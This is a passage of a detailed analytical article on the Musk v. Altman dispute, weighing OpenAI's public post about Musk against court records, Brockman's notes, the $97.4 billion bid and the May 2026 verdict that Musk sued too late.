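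Yet in January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was its "biggest tool". A promise to try is weaker than a commitment, and Musk had some warning that other structures were possible, since the coin offering being discussed that month involved a for-profit subsidiary. He had much less warning of what Brockman had called the true answer, as OpenAI itself says its leaders considered removing him "privately".

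## What did OpenAI's own selection leave out?

OpenAI's post leaves out the reassurances its leaders gave Musk about the nonprofit, everything they told him about the for-profit company in 2018 and 2019, and Brockman's notes about getting rich. Some of this material would have helped OpenAI, but the rest makes it harder to accept the post's statement that "No one ever lied to Elon."

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It promised "just a few examples" and was answering three passages in Musk's filing, so nobody could expect it to print every relevant document. It also printed the sentence about wanting Musk out, which it could have cut. But the post goes beyond those passages to cover Mars, Tesla's software, Musk's resignation and his motives for suing, and it draws a conclusion about everything OpenAI's leaders ever said to him. Readers can't judge that conclusion without knowing what the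 leaders said.

### The reassurances about the nonprofit

On 21 September 2017, the day after Musk's ultimatum, Altman told him that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This overstated his enthusiasm, since he had spent the previous weeks bargaining over a for-profit company that he hoped to run. But he also had a practical reason to like the nonprofit. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email in which Zilis passed Altman's views on to Musk. Altman had mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the effective altruism charitable movement, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

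The same email shows that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and planned to take ten days off to think about how much he wanted to work with them. The judge quotes no private message in which Altman contradicts what he told Musk, and his enthusiasm was probably sincere. But it was a poor guide to what OpenAI would do, because he was unsure about his own future.

Brockman's reassurance may be in Zilis's words rather than his own. In the order published by FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers describes it as an email from Brockman to Zilis, saying he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". But in its October 2025 motion, OpenAI called it a second-hand report, "filtered through Shivon Zilis". OpenAI's description fits the exhibit better, since The Verge describes an email from Zilis to Musk about what the others had told her.

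Zilis also told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". So Musk heard that they wanted to continue but had not yet given the guarantee he wanted, and they never gave it.

The message was true in that the two men preferred continuing with a nonprofit to leaving, the two options Musk had offered them. But it was misleading as a statement of what they most wanted, because they had been negotiating for a for-profit until that week, and by 6 November they had concluded that they "truly" wanted one.

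Brockman gave the last of these reassurances in January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. The post leaves this promise out, which is its clearest case of selective quotation. To show that it had kept Musk informed, OpenAI quotes a line saying that it had "been working on a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering". The judge cites the same exhibit for both that line and the promise. The two belong together because Musk learned both that a new structure was coming and that OpenAI hoped to stay a nonprofit. OpenAI had published the email in December 2024, so it was not hiding the promise, but few readers of the January 2026 post would have looked it up.

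The promise was literally kept, because the nonprofit still exists. But OpenAI says in its motion that it decided that same year, 2018, to create a for-profit subsidiary. Nothing shows that Brockman was insincere in January, though his notes from November, when he wondered about flipping to a for-profit, suggest that he would not have tried very hard to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

OpenAI's lawyers defended the September statements more cautiously than the post does, arguing that they were "at best, expressions of present feeling" and too vague to count as fraud. In one case they cited, the court had found a defendant's statement that he was "committed" to a company too vague. Brockman, by contrast, treated "committed" as a word he could not honestly use. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the lawyers' argument. She thought the statements concerned a potential fact, the existence and maintenance of the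 nonprofit structure, and left it to a jury to decide whether they were fraudulent.

After saying that no one lied, OpenAI adds that "no one ever told him they'd accepted his terms when they hadn't". The records support that narrower claim, but it doesn't answer the whole accusation. Musk's complaint was largely about what the others did not tell him, and concealment or nondisclosure can also be fraud under California law.

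The timing also weakens Musk's complaint, because he stopped the quarterly payments before he received any of these reassurances. In August 2017, his money manager, Jared Birchall, told him that he had "held off" on the usual $5 million payment and asked whether to continue holding off. Musk said yes. The reassurances did not persuade him to resume the payments, so they could have affected only the smaller sums he gave later, mostly for rent.

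### What would take Brockman to $1 billion?

OpenAI's post leaves out three lines by Brockman that the judge had quoted the day before OpenAI published it. In September 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that month that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "the economics". In November, six days after the entry that the post discusses, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

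*'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) dates the $1 billion entry to just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, but the judge gives only the month. In the passage about the economics, Brockman wonders whether he and the others could "overrule" Musk, which suggests he was writing about the talks over a for-profit that ended on 20 September. If so, he was worried about the size of his share. A table of proposed shareholdings from that month, described by The Verge, gave Musk 51.2 percent and the other three founders about 11 percent each. If later investors had not reduced his share, Brockman's stake would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion.

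But "Elon's terms" could also mean Musk's demand after 20 September that the others commit to the nonprofit. That would have ruined the economics, because a nonprofit has no shares. If Brockman wrote the passage then, he was calculating what the nonprofit would cost him at about the time Musk heard that Brockman wanted to continue with it. The reference to overruling Musk makes the earlier date more likely, but not certain.

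Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). This is more believable than a denial would have been. Many founders want to do something important and get rich, and Brockman's notes show him worrying about both.

At trial, Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, about thirty times the sum he had hoped for. Newsday (2026) reported that he had not personally invested any money in OpenAI. In September 2017 he had expected to invest, and had told Musk that he and Altman could put in much more than Sutskever.

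Molo asked Brockman about the $1 billion entry and then why he had not given most of his gains to OpenAI's nonprofit. Bloomberg Law took its headline, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), from this exchange. The $29 billion is presumably his stake minus the $1 billion. The question was dramatic but proved little about 2017. Brockman could not have known then that OpenAI would be worth $852 billion by the trial, and keeping his gains in 2026 is not evidence that he lied in 2017.

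In the notes that OpenAI printed, Brockman recorded Musk's complaint that the people named on the website "haven't contributed". Brockman had promised $100,000 in an email asking for donations to the new lab, but he admitted in his deposition that he never gave it. He also did not believe that Altman had given the $10 million mentioned in the same email.

Brockman also had a financial tie to Altman. OpenAI initially paid him partly with a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal wealth, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a report on his testimony. Brockman said Musk did not know about the stake at first, but that he and Altman disclosed it in 2017 when Musk asked. Musk had good reason to want to know, because Brockman was helping to choose between him and Altman as chief executive that year. The same report says Molo repeatedly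 asked Brockman whether his conduct made him "morally bankrupt", a phrase from Brockman's own notes, and Brockman said he didn't think so.

A reply to three passages about the nonprofit didn't have to include any of this, but OpenAI chose to discuss money in the post. It said that Musk wanted $80 billion for Mars and thought he "needed and deserved majority equity", and gave no document for either claim. It left out a document it had showing what its own president wanted from the same negotiations, so the post showed only Musk bargaining for a fortune.

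### The gap in the November notes

In the third extract, OpenAI replaces part of Brockman's November entry with an ellipsis. The omitted text comes between his worries before the meeting and Musk's reply during it. It probably included the line, quoted by the judge, about wanting "more results in the non-profit" and raising funds there.

If that is right, OpenAI cut the words that matter most to its conclusion. To decide whether anyone lied to Musk at the meeting, a reader needs to know what the two men told him. OpenAI printed Musk's half of the conversation and paraphrased the other half in its commentary, which says the founders decided to try fundraising in the nonprofit "for a time". The judge's quotation does not contain "for a time". Without that phrase, the statement sounds more like a plan to remain a nonprofit, which is how Musk says he understood it.

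The omitted line is not damning. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise funds in the nonprofit, at least that day, and they did not promise never to do anything else. Printing the line might have helped OpenAI. OpenAI also marked the cut, which Musk's lawyers did not do when they dropped "just without him" from the end of a sentence.

Other sentences could also come from the gap. OpenAI's lawyer read out "real decision is fire Elon" at trial, and the post quotes Sutskever's moral objection to removing Musk only in its commentary. Both come from the November entry, but OpenAI printed only parts of it, so they may belong elsewhere in the entry. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to publish each admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. on the day, and the jury saw Brockman's journal in May. But the main news reports of his testimony quote only pieces of the entry, and none reproduces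 the missing passage. Its length and the rest of its contents remain unclear.

### What OpenAI told Musk about the for-profit

The post skips the years between Musk's resignation in February 2018 and the launch of xAI. It does not mention OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary at the centre of the lawsuit, or Microsoft's investments in it. The omission is odd because the documents from those years include some of OpenAI's best evidence.

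OpenAI's post left out an early objection to its commercial plans. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman sent Microsoft plans for a commercial venture in AI training hardware and related services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about the donors, but he raised this objection a year before there was a for-profit OpenAI.

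Musk still heard a good deal in the following months, though. Zilis told him in April that OpenAI's first funding round would probably come mostly from Reid Hoffman, with some money from companies, and she sent another update in July. On 31 August 2018, Altman emailed him the term sheet for OpenAI LP, which set out the proposed terms for investors, and said he looked forward to feedback, but Musk did not reply.

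The term sheet was mostly reassuring. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", said OpenAI might never make a profit, and put the mission ahead of any obligation to make one. The nonprofit's directors would owe their duties only to the nonprofit. Altman wrote in his email that he did not expect to take any equity.

Zilis forwarded the term sheet to Birchall the same day, and he called it a "[p]retty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to describe OpenAI as a noble cause when its investors would be so focused on their returns. His reaction is strong evidence that OpenAI had not disguised what it was doing, since he managed Musk's donations and understood the structure within hours. It is weaker evidence of what Musk himself understood, unless Birchall told him. But Musk had received the same document, and that November he wrote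 to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, that Altman still updated him every few weeks.

On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had created the "capped-for profit company" and raised its first round, and that all the investors were clear they "should never expect a profit". Zilis followed up about the part on Musk's departure from the board, and Altman texted Musk before the launch to check the wording. On 11 March, the day of the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI". OpenAI's motion presents this as his answer to the draft, while the judge says he was responding to press coverage, but on either account he knew that the for-profit existed.

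In April, Altman asked Musk for time to talk about Microsoft's investment. Altman also told Musk in 2022 that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company, and that Musk had not wanted it. Musk later accused OpenAI of hiding that company, but if Altman was right, Musk would have known about it from the offer.

These messages did not mention the size of the profit cap, which was more than $250 billion, or the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property to the subsidiary. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that "[n]o evidence suggests" Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the specifics of the cap.

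The cap was the more serious omission. Altman warned Musk that investors should never expect a profit, but did not tell him the cap on their returns. A donor who read that warning would not have imagined returns as large as those in Microsoft's agreement of July 2019, which gave it rights to as much as $20 billion in profits on an investment of $1 billion. The warning was not necessarily false, since an investment can be very likely to fail and still have a high limit on what it may pay.

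The transfer is less clear. It took place after OpenAI had created the subsidiary, so the term sheet and the draft could at most have described it as a plan. The judge's sentence covers only what Altman shared, and Musk had other sources. Zilis joined OpenAI's board after Musk left it. In July 2020 Chris Clark, then an OpenAI executive, told Birchall that the for-profit would take over the rent, suggested a final donation of $570,000, and said OpenAI would understand if Musk preferred "to just stop everything now". If the for-profit was going to pay the office rent, it presumably employed the people working there. Musk's side could have asked, but Clark did not tell Birchall that the nonprofit had handed over nearly all its technology.

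Musk knew in 2019 that OpenAI had a for-profit arm with outside investors, but there is no sign that Altman told him how much those investors could earn or how little would stay in the nonprofit. The term sheet and Birchall's reply would have answered the charge of secrecy better than anything in the post. They would also have drawn attention to the cap on investors' returns, which would have been hard to defend in a post about what Musk had left out.

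## Was the lawsuit an attempt to slow a competitor, as the post says?

The lawsuit was probably in part an attempt to slow a competitor. Musk ran xAI, a direct rival of OpenAI, when he sued, and his February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets looks more like an effort to obstruct the company than to buy it. But he had complained about OpenAI becoming more commercial before he founded xAI, and people outside the lawsuit raised similar objections. In the post, OpenAI calls the suit part of a "strategy of harassment" meant to hold it back and help xAI. It had set out its evidence in its counterclaims nine months earlier.

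### The grievance and the rival company

According to those counterclaims, which OpenAI (2025) filed on 9 April of that year, Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada as a for-profit PBC in March 2023 but did not announce it publicly until 12 July. Days after incorporating it, he backed a call for a six-month pause on any AI more advanced than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had just released. A few weeks later, his personal lawyer demanded OpenAI's internal documents, saying that Musk, as a former donor and director, wanted to be sure Microsoft was not exploiting OpenAI. When OpenAI asked for the usual limits on how Musk could use the documents, the lawyer replied that OpenAI would "regret this conversation".

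Hundreds of AI researchers supported the same pause, so Musk's support for it is weak evidence that he was trying to slow OpenAI. The demand for documents is stronger evidence, because Musk presented himself as a worried donor and, by OpenAI's account, did not mention that he was building a competitor.

But Musk's complaint was older than xAI, so he cannot have invented it to help that company. In 2022 he told Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation felt like a "bait and switch", and Altman answered, "I agree it feels bad." Gold reported in *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown* that Musk's lawyers showed the jury these messages.

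The timing of the lawsuit fits either a sincere grievance or an attempt to slow a competitor. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made OpenAI famous, which gave Musk more reason both to feel cheated as a former donor and to compete. In 2023, he founded xAI and hired lawyers to investigate his claims.

Part of the lawsuit was openly about competition. In the amended complaint of November 2024, Musk and xAI accused OpenAI of making investors promise not to fund rivals such as xAI. The claim about Musk's donations was separate, since xAI had never given OpenAI anything.

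### The $97.4 billion bid

On 4 February 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring. Six days later, before she had ruled, his lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, many of them long-standing backers of Musk's companies. The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February.

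OpenAI calls the bid a sham. It says the bid letter contained no evidence of financing, none of the investors had examined the business, and Musk's lawyer gave the letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. It also says the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

The best evidence comes from one of the bidders, Ron Baron, a fund manager and longtime investor in Musk's businesses, who discussed the offer on CNBC. By OpenAI's account, he admitted that he had done very little work on it and had committed $5 million, about 1/20,000 of the price. OpenAI says he also suggested that the purpose was to obtain "discovery", meaning legal access to an opponent's documents, and to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI was paraphrasing a live interview, and Baron may have misunderstood what he had joined, but a serious buyer would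 normally have told his partners what they were buying.

Musk's lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, according to an Axios article that OpenAI cites. That supports OpenAI's view that he did not mainly want to buy the assets. It also fits his stated goal of stopping the conversion through the lawsuit.

One of OpenAI's objections was that the bid artificially raised the floor for the nonprofit's valuation. That is an odd objection from a charity, because the nonprofit was about to exchange its interest in the business for shares in the new company, and a higher valuation would have entitled it to more shares. The amount bid was not absurd, since OpenAI later valued the stake the nonprofit received at about $130 billion.

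Still, the bid is hard to reconcile with Musk's account of himself as the charity's protector. If the board had accepted, the nonprofit would have sold its technology to a group led by OpenAI's competitor for a great deal of money.

### What became of the counterclaims?

OpenAI filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI, one for unfair competition and one for interference with its business. It asked for damages, including punitive damages, and an order forbidding further interference.

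Both claims are about the bid. OpenAI described the lawsuits, the demand for documents and Musk's posts as a pattern of harassment, but used them mainly to argue that he would do something similar again. A win for OpenAI would therefore have meant that a court found the bid unlawful, not the suit over the charity.

Some of OpenAI's other allegations have less evidence behind them. OpenAI says Musk privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, a data centre venture, after the company announced it in January 2025, but it names no investors and cites no source.

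Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, but she refused in August 2025, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. She had placed the counterclaims in the later phase of the case, and they were still undecided when the jury gave its verdict in May 2026, according to Local News Matters. Molo said then that an appeal should go ahead without waiting for them. No ruling on them has been reported since, so OpenAI has yet to prove its harassment case in court.

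### A message two days before the trial

On 25 April 2026 Musk messaged Brockman to find out whether OpenAI was interested in settling. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week, and added, "If you insist, so it will be."

OpenAI's lawyers quoted the exchange in a court filing on 3 May. They argued that it tended to prove "motive and bias", specifically that Musk was suing to attack a competitor and its leaders. Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit it as evidence, so the jury never saw it. Gold reported that she refused because the lawyers should have offered it while Musk was on the witness stand.

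The message is a threat, and it shows that Musk expected the trial to hurt both men's reputations and was willing to use that as leverage. It is stronger evidence of personal hostility than of a plan to help xAI, which the quoted words do not mention. OpenAI chose which words to quote, just as Musk's lawyers did with Brockman's notes. The quotations do not include any terms Musk had in mind, which would be better evidence of his aims than the insult.

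### Musk's other cases against OpenAI

Musk's companies opened two more cases in 2025. In September xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI engineers to get at the company's trade secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. In March xAI filed a narrower complaint centred on the engineer Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed that too on 15 June, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). She thought it would be "futile" for xAI to continue and did not allow another attempt (Reuters, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees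 from xAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

The other case, in a federal court in Texas, has lasted longer. xAI and Musk's social network X accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. They said Apple shut out rival chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. On 14 September 2026 they settled with Apple on undisclosed terms and gave up the right to bring their claims against it again, while the claims against OpenAI continued (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the court ruled that it was not relevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case in March 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by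 the Chinese news site ifeng.

These cases show that Musk is willing to fight OpenAI in court wherever he can, and the trade secret case was weak. On its page about Musk, OpenAI goes further and says that courts "have so far seen these baseless lawsuits for what they are". The page lists the May verdict, the trade secret dismissal and a complaint that Brazil's competition regulator rejected, but not the Texas case, which no court has found baseless.

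Musk has more to gain from OpenAI's troubles now than when he first sued. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, renamed it SpaceXAI and sold shares to the public in June. OpenAI confidentially filed for its own share sale the same month, so the two companies now compete for investors as well as customers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez described in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (2026).

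### Critics with nothing to win

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief arguing that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit gave up control of the business. None of them was suing or stood to receive damages. Gonzalez Rogers did not let them file the brief.

Their brief is good evidence that a person could object to the conversion without wanting to help xAI. It is weaker support for Musk's own claim, because they relied partly on OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, and by then Musk had left the board and made most of his donations. They were also objecting to a plan that OpenAI says it later changed, leaving the nonprofit in control of the company.

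The state attorneys general, who usually enforce charitable trusts, were less helpful to Musk. He wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware several times, and according to OpenAI he asked them to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets. California's attorney general declined to join his suit, and neither office objected to the restructuring in October 2025. That counts against Musk, but not heavily, because both offices had negotiated with OpenAI and California's agreement included a statement that it had "no impact on any other case".

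In January 2026 the judge found enough evidence to send Musk's claims to a jury. That was a harder test than OpenAI's counterclaims had passed, because she was now considering documents and sworn testimony, not just allegations. Her ruling did not mean that Musk was right, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Bloomberg Government that the lawsuit "continues to be baseless".

Musk tried to answer the charge of self-interest in early April 2026, about three weeks before the trial, by asking that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" and said he was trying to "recast his public narrative", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

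The offer is some evidence that Musk wasn't suing for money, since he was giving up a claim to as much as $150 billion. But he made it late, and it doesn't show that he wasn't trying to slow a competitor. The business would have had to pay the same amount whoever received it. Musk still wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the conversion, and xAI would have benefited from both.

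### Motive and merit

The change also came about two weeks after a ruling that made Musk's finances a subject for the trial. He had asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI's business, its chatbot Grok and the 2025 bid, calling it irrelevant and prejudicial. She mostly refused in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 25 March. She wrote that his involvement in xAI was "highly relevant", particularly how xAI was organised and how far it competed with OpenAI, and that his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". But she said she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its incorporation papers.

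The judge ruled that, in deciding whether to believe Musk, the jury could consider the possibility that he had sued to help xAI. She did not rule that this was his motive.

Musk's motive does not determine whether his claim was sound. That depends on whether OpenAI held his donations on a charitable trust and, if so, whether it broke that trust. The answers rest on what the parties said and did between 2015 and 2025, and would be the same if Musk had never founded xAI. A competitor can bring a sound claim, and often has the best reason to look for one and the money to pursue it. The former employees had purer motives, but they would have lost if they had sued over donations they never made.

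OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, said outside the courthouse in May that the verdict confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Tom's Hardware. But the jury decided only that Musk sued too late, which doesn't establish his motive.

Musk's legal complaint was about what OpenAI did with a charity's money, and he did not build xAI with charitable donations. This weakens the accusation that he was "hypocritical", although it looks bad for someone who runs a for-profit AI company to sue another for making a profit.

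OpenAI's argument from motive also applies to its own side. If Musk's interest in xAI is a reason to doubt his memory of 2017, then Brockman's memory is also open to doubt, because he has a stake of almost $30 billion. For both men, the documents written at the time are safer evidence than the testimony. But no email could fully settle what Musk understood when he gave the money, or when he realised that OpenAI had changed. The jury had to decide how far to trust him on those points, and it could fairly count his rivalry with OpenAI against him.

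## What did the judge and jury decide, and which of the post's claims did they settle?

The jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had misled him or broken a charitable trust, so the outcome settled none of the post's claims about 2017 and 2018. The evidence most relevant to the deadline came from the years after Musk left the board, which the post does not cover.

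### Why the judge sent the case to a jury

In January the judge was deciding only whether a reasonable jury could side with Musk. She had hinted at her answer on 7 January. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk at the founding that OpenAI would not become a for-profit. She had then scheduled the trial for 30 March, but it began four weeks later.

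OpenAI's first argument against the charitable trust claim was that Musk had no right to bring it, since a donor cannot normally enforce a charitable trust. In the order published by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA. The university accepted the money but failed to hire anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue. She thought Musk was in the same position. It made no difference that his money had passed through donor-advised funds, because the funds had given it to OpenAI on his advice.

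OpenAI also argued that Musk had made an ordinary gift. The judge found a real dispute about whether he had attached his two terms, openness and nonprofit status. She rejected the idea that a donor must ask for something beyond what the charity already does. She wrote that a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital ordinarily does such research.

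In May she gave the jury a narrower example, saying that a gift for research "on a particular disease" would count and a gift to the hospital generally would not, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026). That wording made it easier for OpenAI to argue that Musk's purpose, safe and open AI for the benefit of humanity, was too general to create a trust.

The fraud claim required Musk to prove more: that someone knowingly deceived him to make him rely on the deception, that he reasonably did so, and that he suffered a loss. OpenAI's lawyers cited his testimony that he suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and argued that he could hardly have relied on people he suspected. The judge answered that a suspicion did not prove he knew he could not trust them, and that he later gave OpenAI millions of dollars more. She let the constructive fraud claim go ahead because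 it depended on the charitable trust claim, which had survived.

In this context, the judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive. She was saying that a jury would be allowed to read the notes that way, without finding that this reading was correct. Still, OpenAI cannot dismiss the sentence altogether, because the judge would have had to throw out the fraud claim if no reasonable juror could have seen an intent to deceive in the evidence.

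### Musk drops the fraud claims

No jury chose between the two readings, because Musk gave up the fraud claims three days before jury selection. On Friday 24 April the judge agreed to his request to "streamline" the case, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. Of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, two remained for trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also went to the jury but is not included in that count.

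Musk had abandoned some of his other claims and lost others. Nine more, mostly antitrust claims, were still pending in January for the later phase of the lawsuit, and the jury did not consider them.

Musk had a good reason to drop the fraud claims besides simplifying the trial. Fraud was probably his hardest claim to prove, because he had stopped his quarterly payments before the reassurances came. Without the fraud claims, he no longer had to prove that anyone had lied. His lawyers had already conceded in January that the unjust enrichment claim rested on an implied agreement, not fraud. From 24 April, the jury could therefore have decided every remaining claim without ruling on OpenAI's statement that "No one ever lied to Elon."

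Brockman's notes mattered much less legally once the fraud claims were gone, because Musk no longer had to prove what Brockman had intended. Musk's lawyers could still use the notes to attack Brockman's credibility, and Molo did so at length. They could also argue that it was unjust for Brockman to keep a fortune he had been thinking about since 2017.

The notes were weaker evidence of a charitable trust. Whether one existed depended on the terms on which Musk gave his money, and Brockman wrote the November notes after Musk had made most of his donations. When Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit from Musk, he seems to have felt that Musk had some moral claim to it, but he did not mention any conditions on the donations.

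The notes could help either side on the question of timing. If Brockman had hidden what he wanted, that would help explain why Musk did not see the conversion coming. But according to the September call notes, Musk himself discussed how to move away from a nonprofit.

### The trial and the verdict

By 23 April Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into two stages, one on liability and one on remedies, and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). A judge is free to reject an advisory jury's verdict, but Gonzalez Rogers had said she would probably follow it on liability. She would decide the remedies alone.

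The judge held jury selection on 27 April and seated nine jurors that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*. Over 11 days, the jurors heard more than 20 witnesses, including five experts who charged between $1,375 and $5,000 an hour. The judge gave the jurors 17 pages of instructions on Thursday 14 May, and they began deliberating the following Monday.

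The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), and the jurors first had to decide whether the claims were filed too late. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that they answered "yes" when asked whether the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust claim, and "yes" again for unjust enrichment. After those two answers, the form's instructions required them to skip the remaining questions.

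| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Date sued | Cut-off date | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC | Two years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 | Not reached |

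The jurors reached a unanimous verdict in about two hours. The judge accepted it as the court's own the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims orally, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports, and the claim against Microsoft was dismissed with the others. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

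This was consistent with her January ruling. The evidence then conflicted, so she refused to dismiss the claims as late. In May, she and the jury could weigh that evidence and decide whom to believe.

### How the deadline worked

The time limit for each claim started when Musk knew, or should have known, that he could bring it. If that was before the claim's cut-off date, the claim was too late.

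MLex's summary gives August 2021 as the cut-off for every claim against OpenAI and its leaders. But Piedmont Exedra and the legal writer Finet, in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, both report a two-year limit for unjust enrichment, which the judge had also applied in January. Musk told the jury that he did not conclude the others were betraying their promise until late 2022, only a few months after the two-year cut-off.

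Musk's case on timing depended on OpenAI's third big deal with Microsoft, in January 2023, being different from the first two. Those were made in July 2019 and March 2021, before the August 2021 cut-off. Musk said they had not troubled him, partly because the investors' returns were capped. He said the 2023 deal was the one that "stole the charity", and Molo called it a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument.

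The 2023 deal was much bigger than the earlier ones. Microsoft invested $10 billion and could receive up to $60 billion, a limit that would rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. But the 2019 deal was the most generous relative to the money invested. It let Microsoft make up to 20 times its investment, compared with six times under each of the other two deals before any annual increase. Musk may not have known those figures in 2019, but they make it harder to argue that OpenAI's character changed only in 2023.

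The defendants relied on what OpenAI's leaders had told Musk in 2018 and 2019, and on what he had written. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he posted that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly returned to the word "captured". Finet reports that Musk replied that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

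Those posts were probably the hardest evidence for Musk to explain. He said he had donated on two conditions, one of which was openness. Almost a year before the August 2021 cut-off, he had publicly suggested that OpenAI was no longer meeting that condition. Altman's reassurance addressed only the other one. Musk also made his last payment in the same month as the posts, so he cannot have relied on anything he heard later when deciding to give.

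Musk's best reply was that he did not know how far OpenAI had gone, since Altman seems not to have told him the size of the profit cap or that technology had been transferred out of the nonprofit. That might have persuaded the jury if it had only had to decide what he knew, but it also had to consider what he should have known. As a former co-chairman with lawyers, a money manager and a close adviser on OpenAI's board, he was well placed to find out.

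Piedmont Exedra observed that both sides had to argue carefully. OpenAI and Microsoft said that Musk had known about his claims for years, but also that he had no valid claims. To hold both positions, they had to argue that if there had been a breach, Musk found out, or should have, in time to sue earlier. The jury's answer is also conditional, because jurors could find the claims late without deciding whether there had been a breach.

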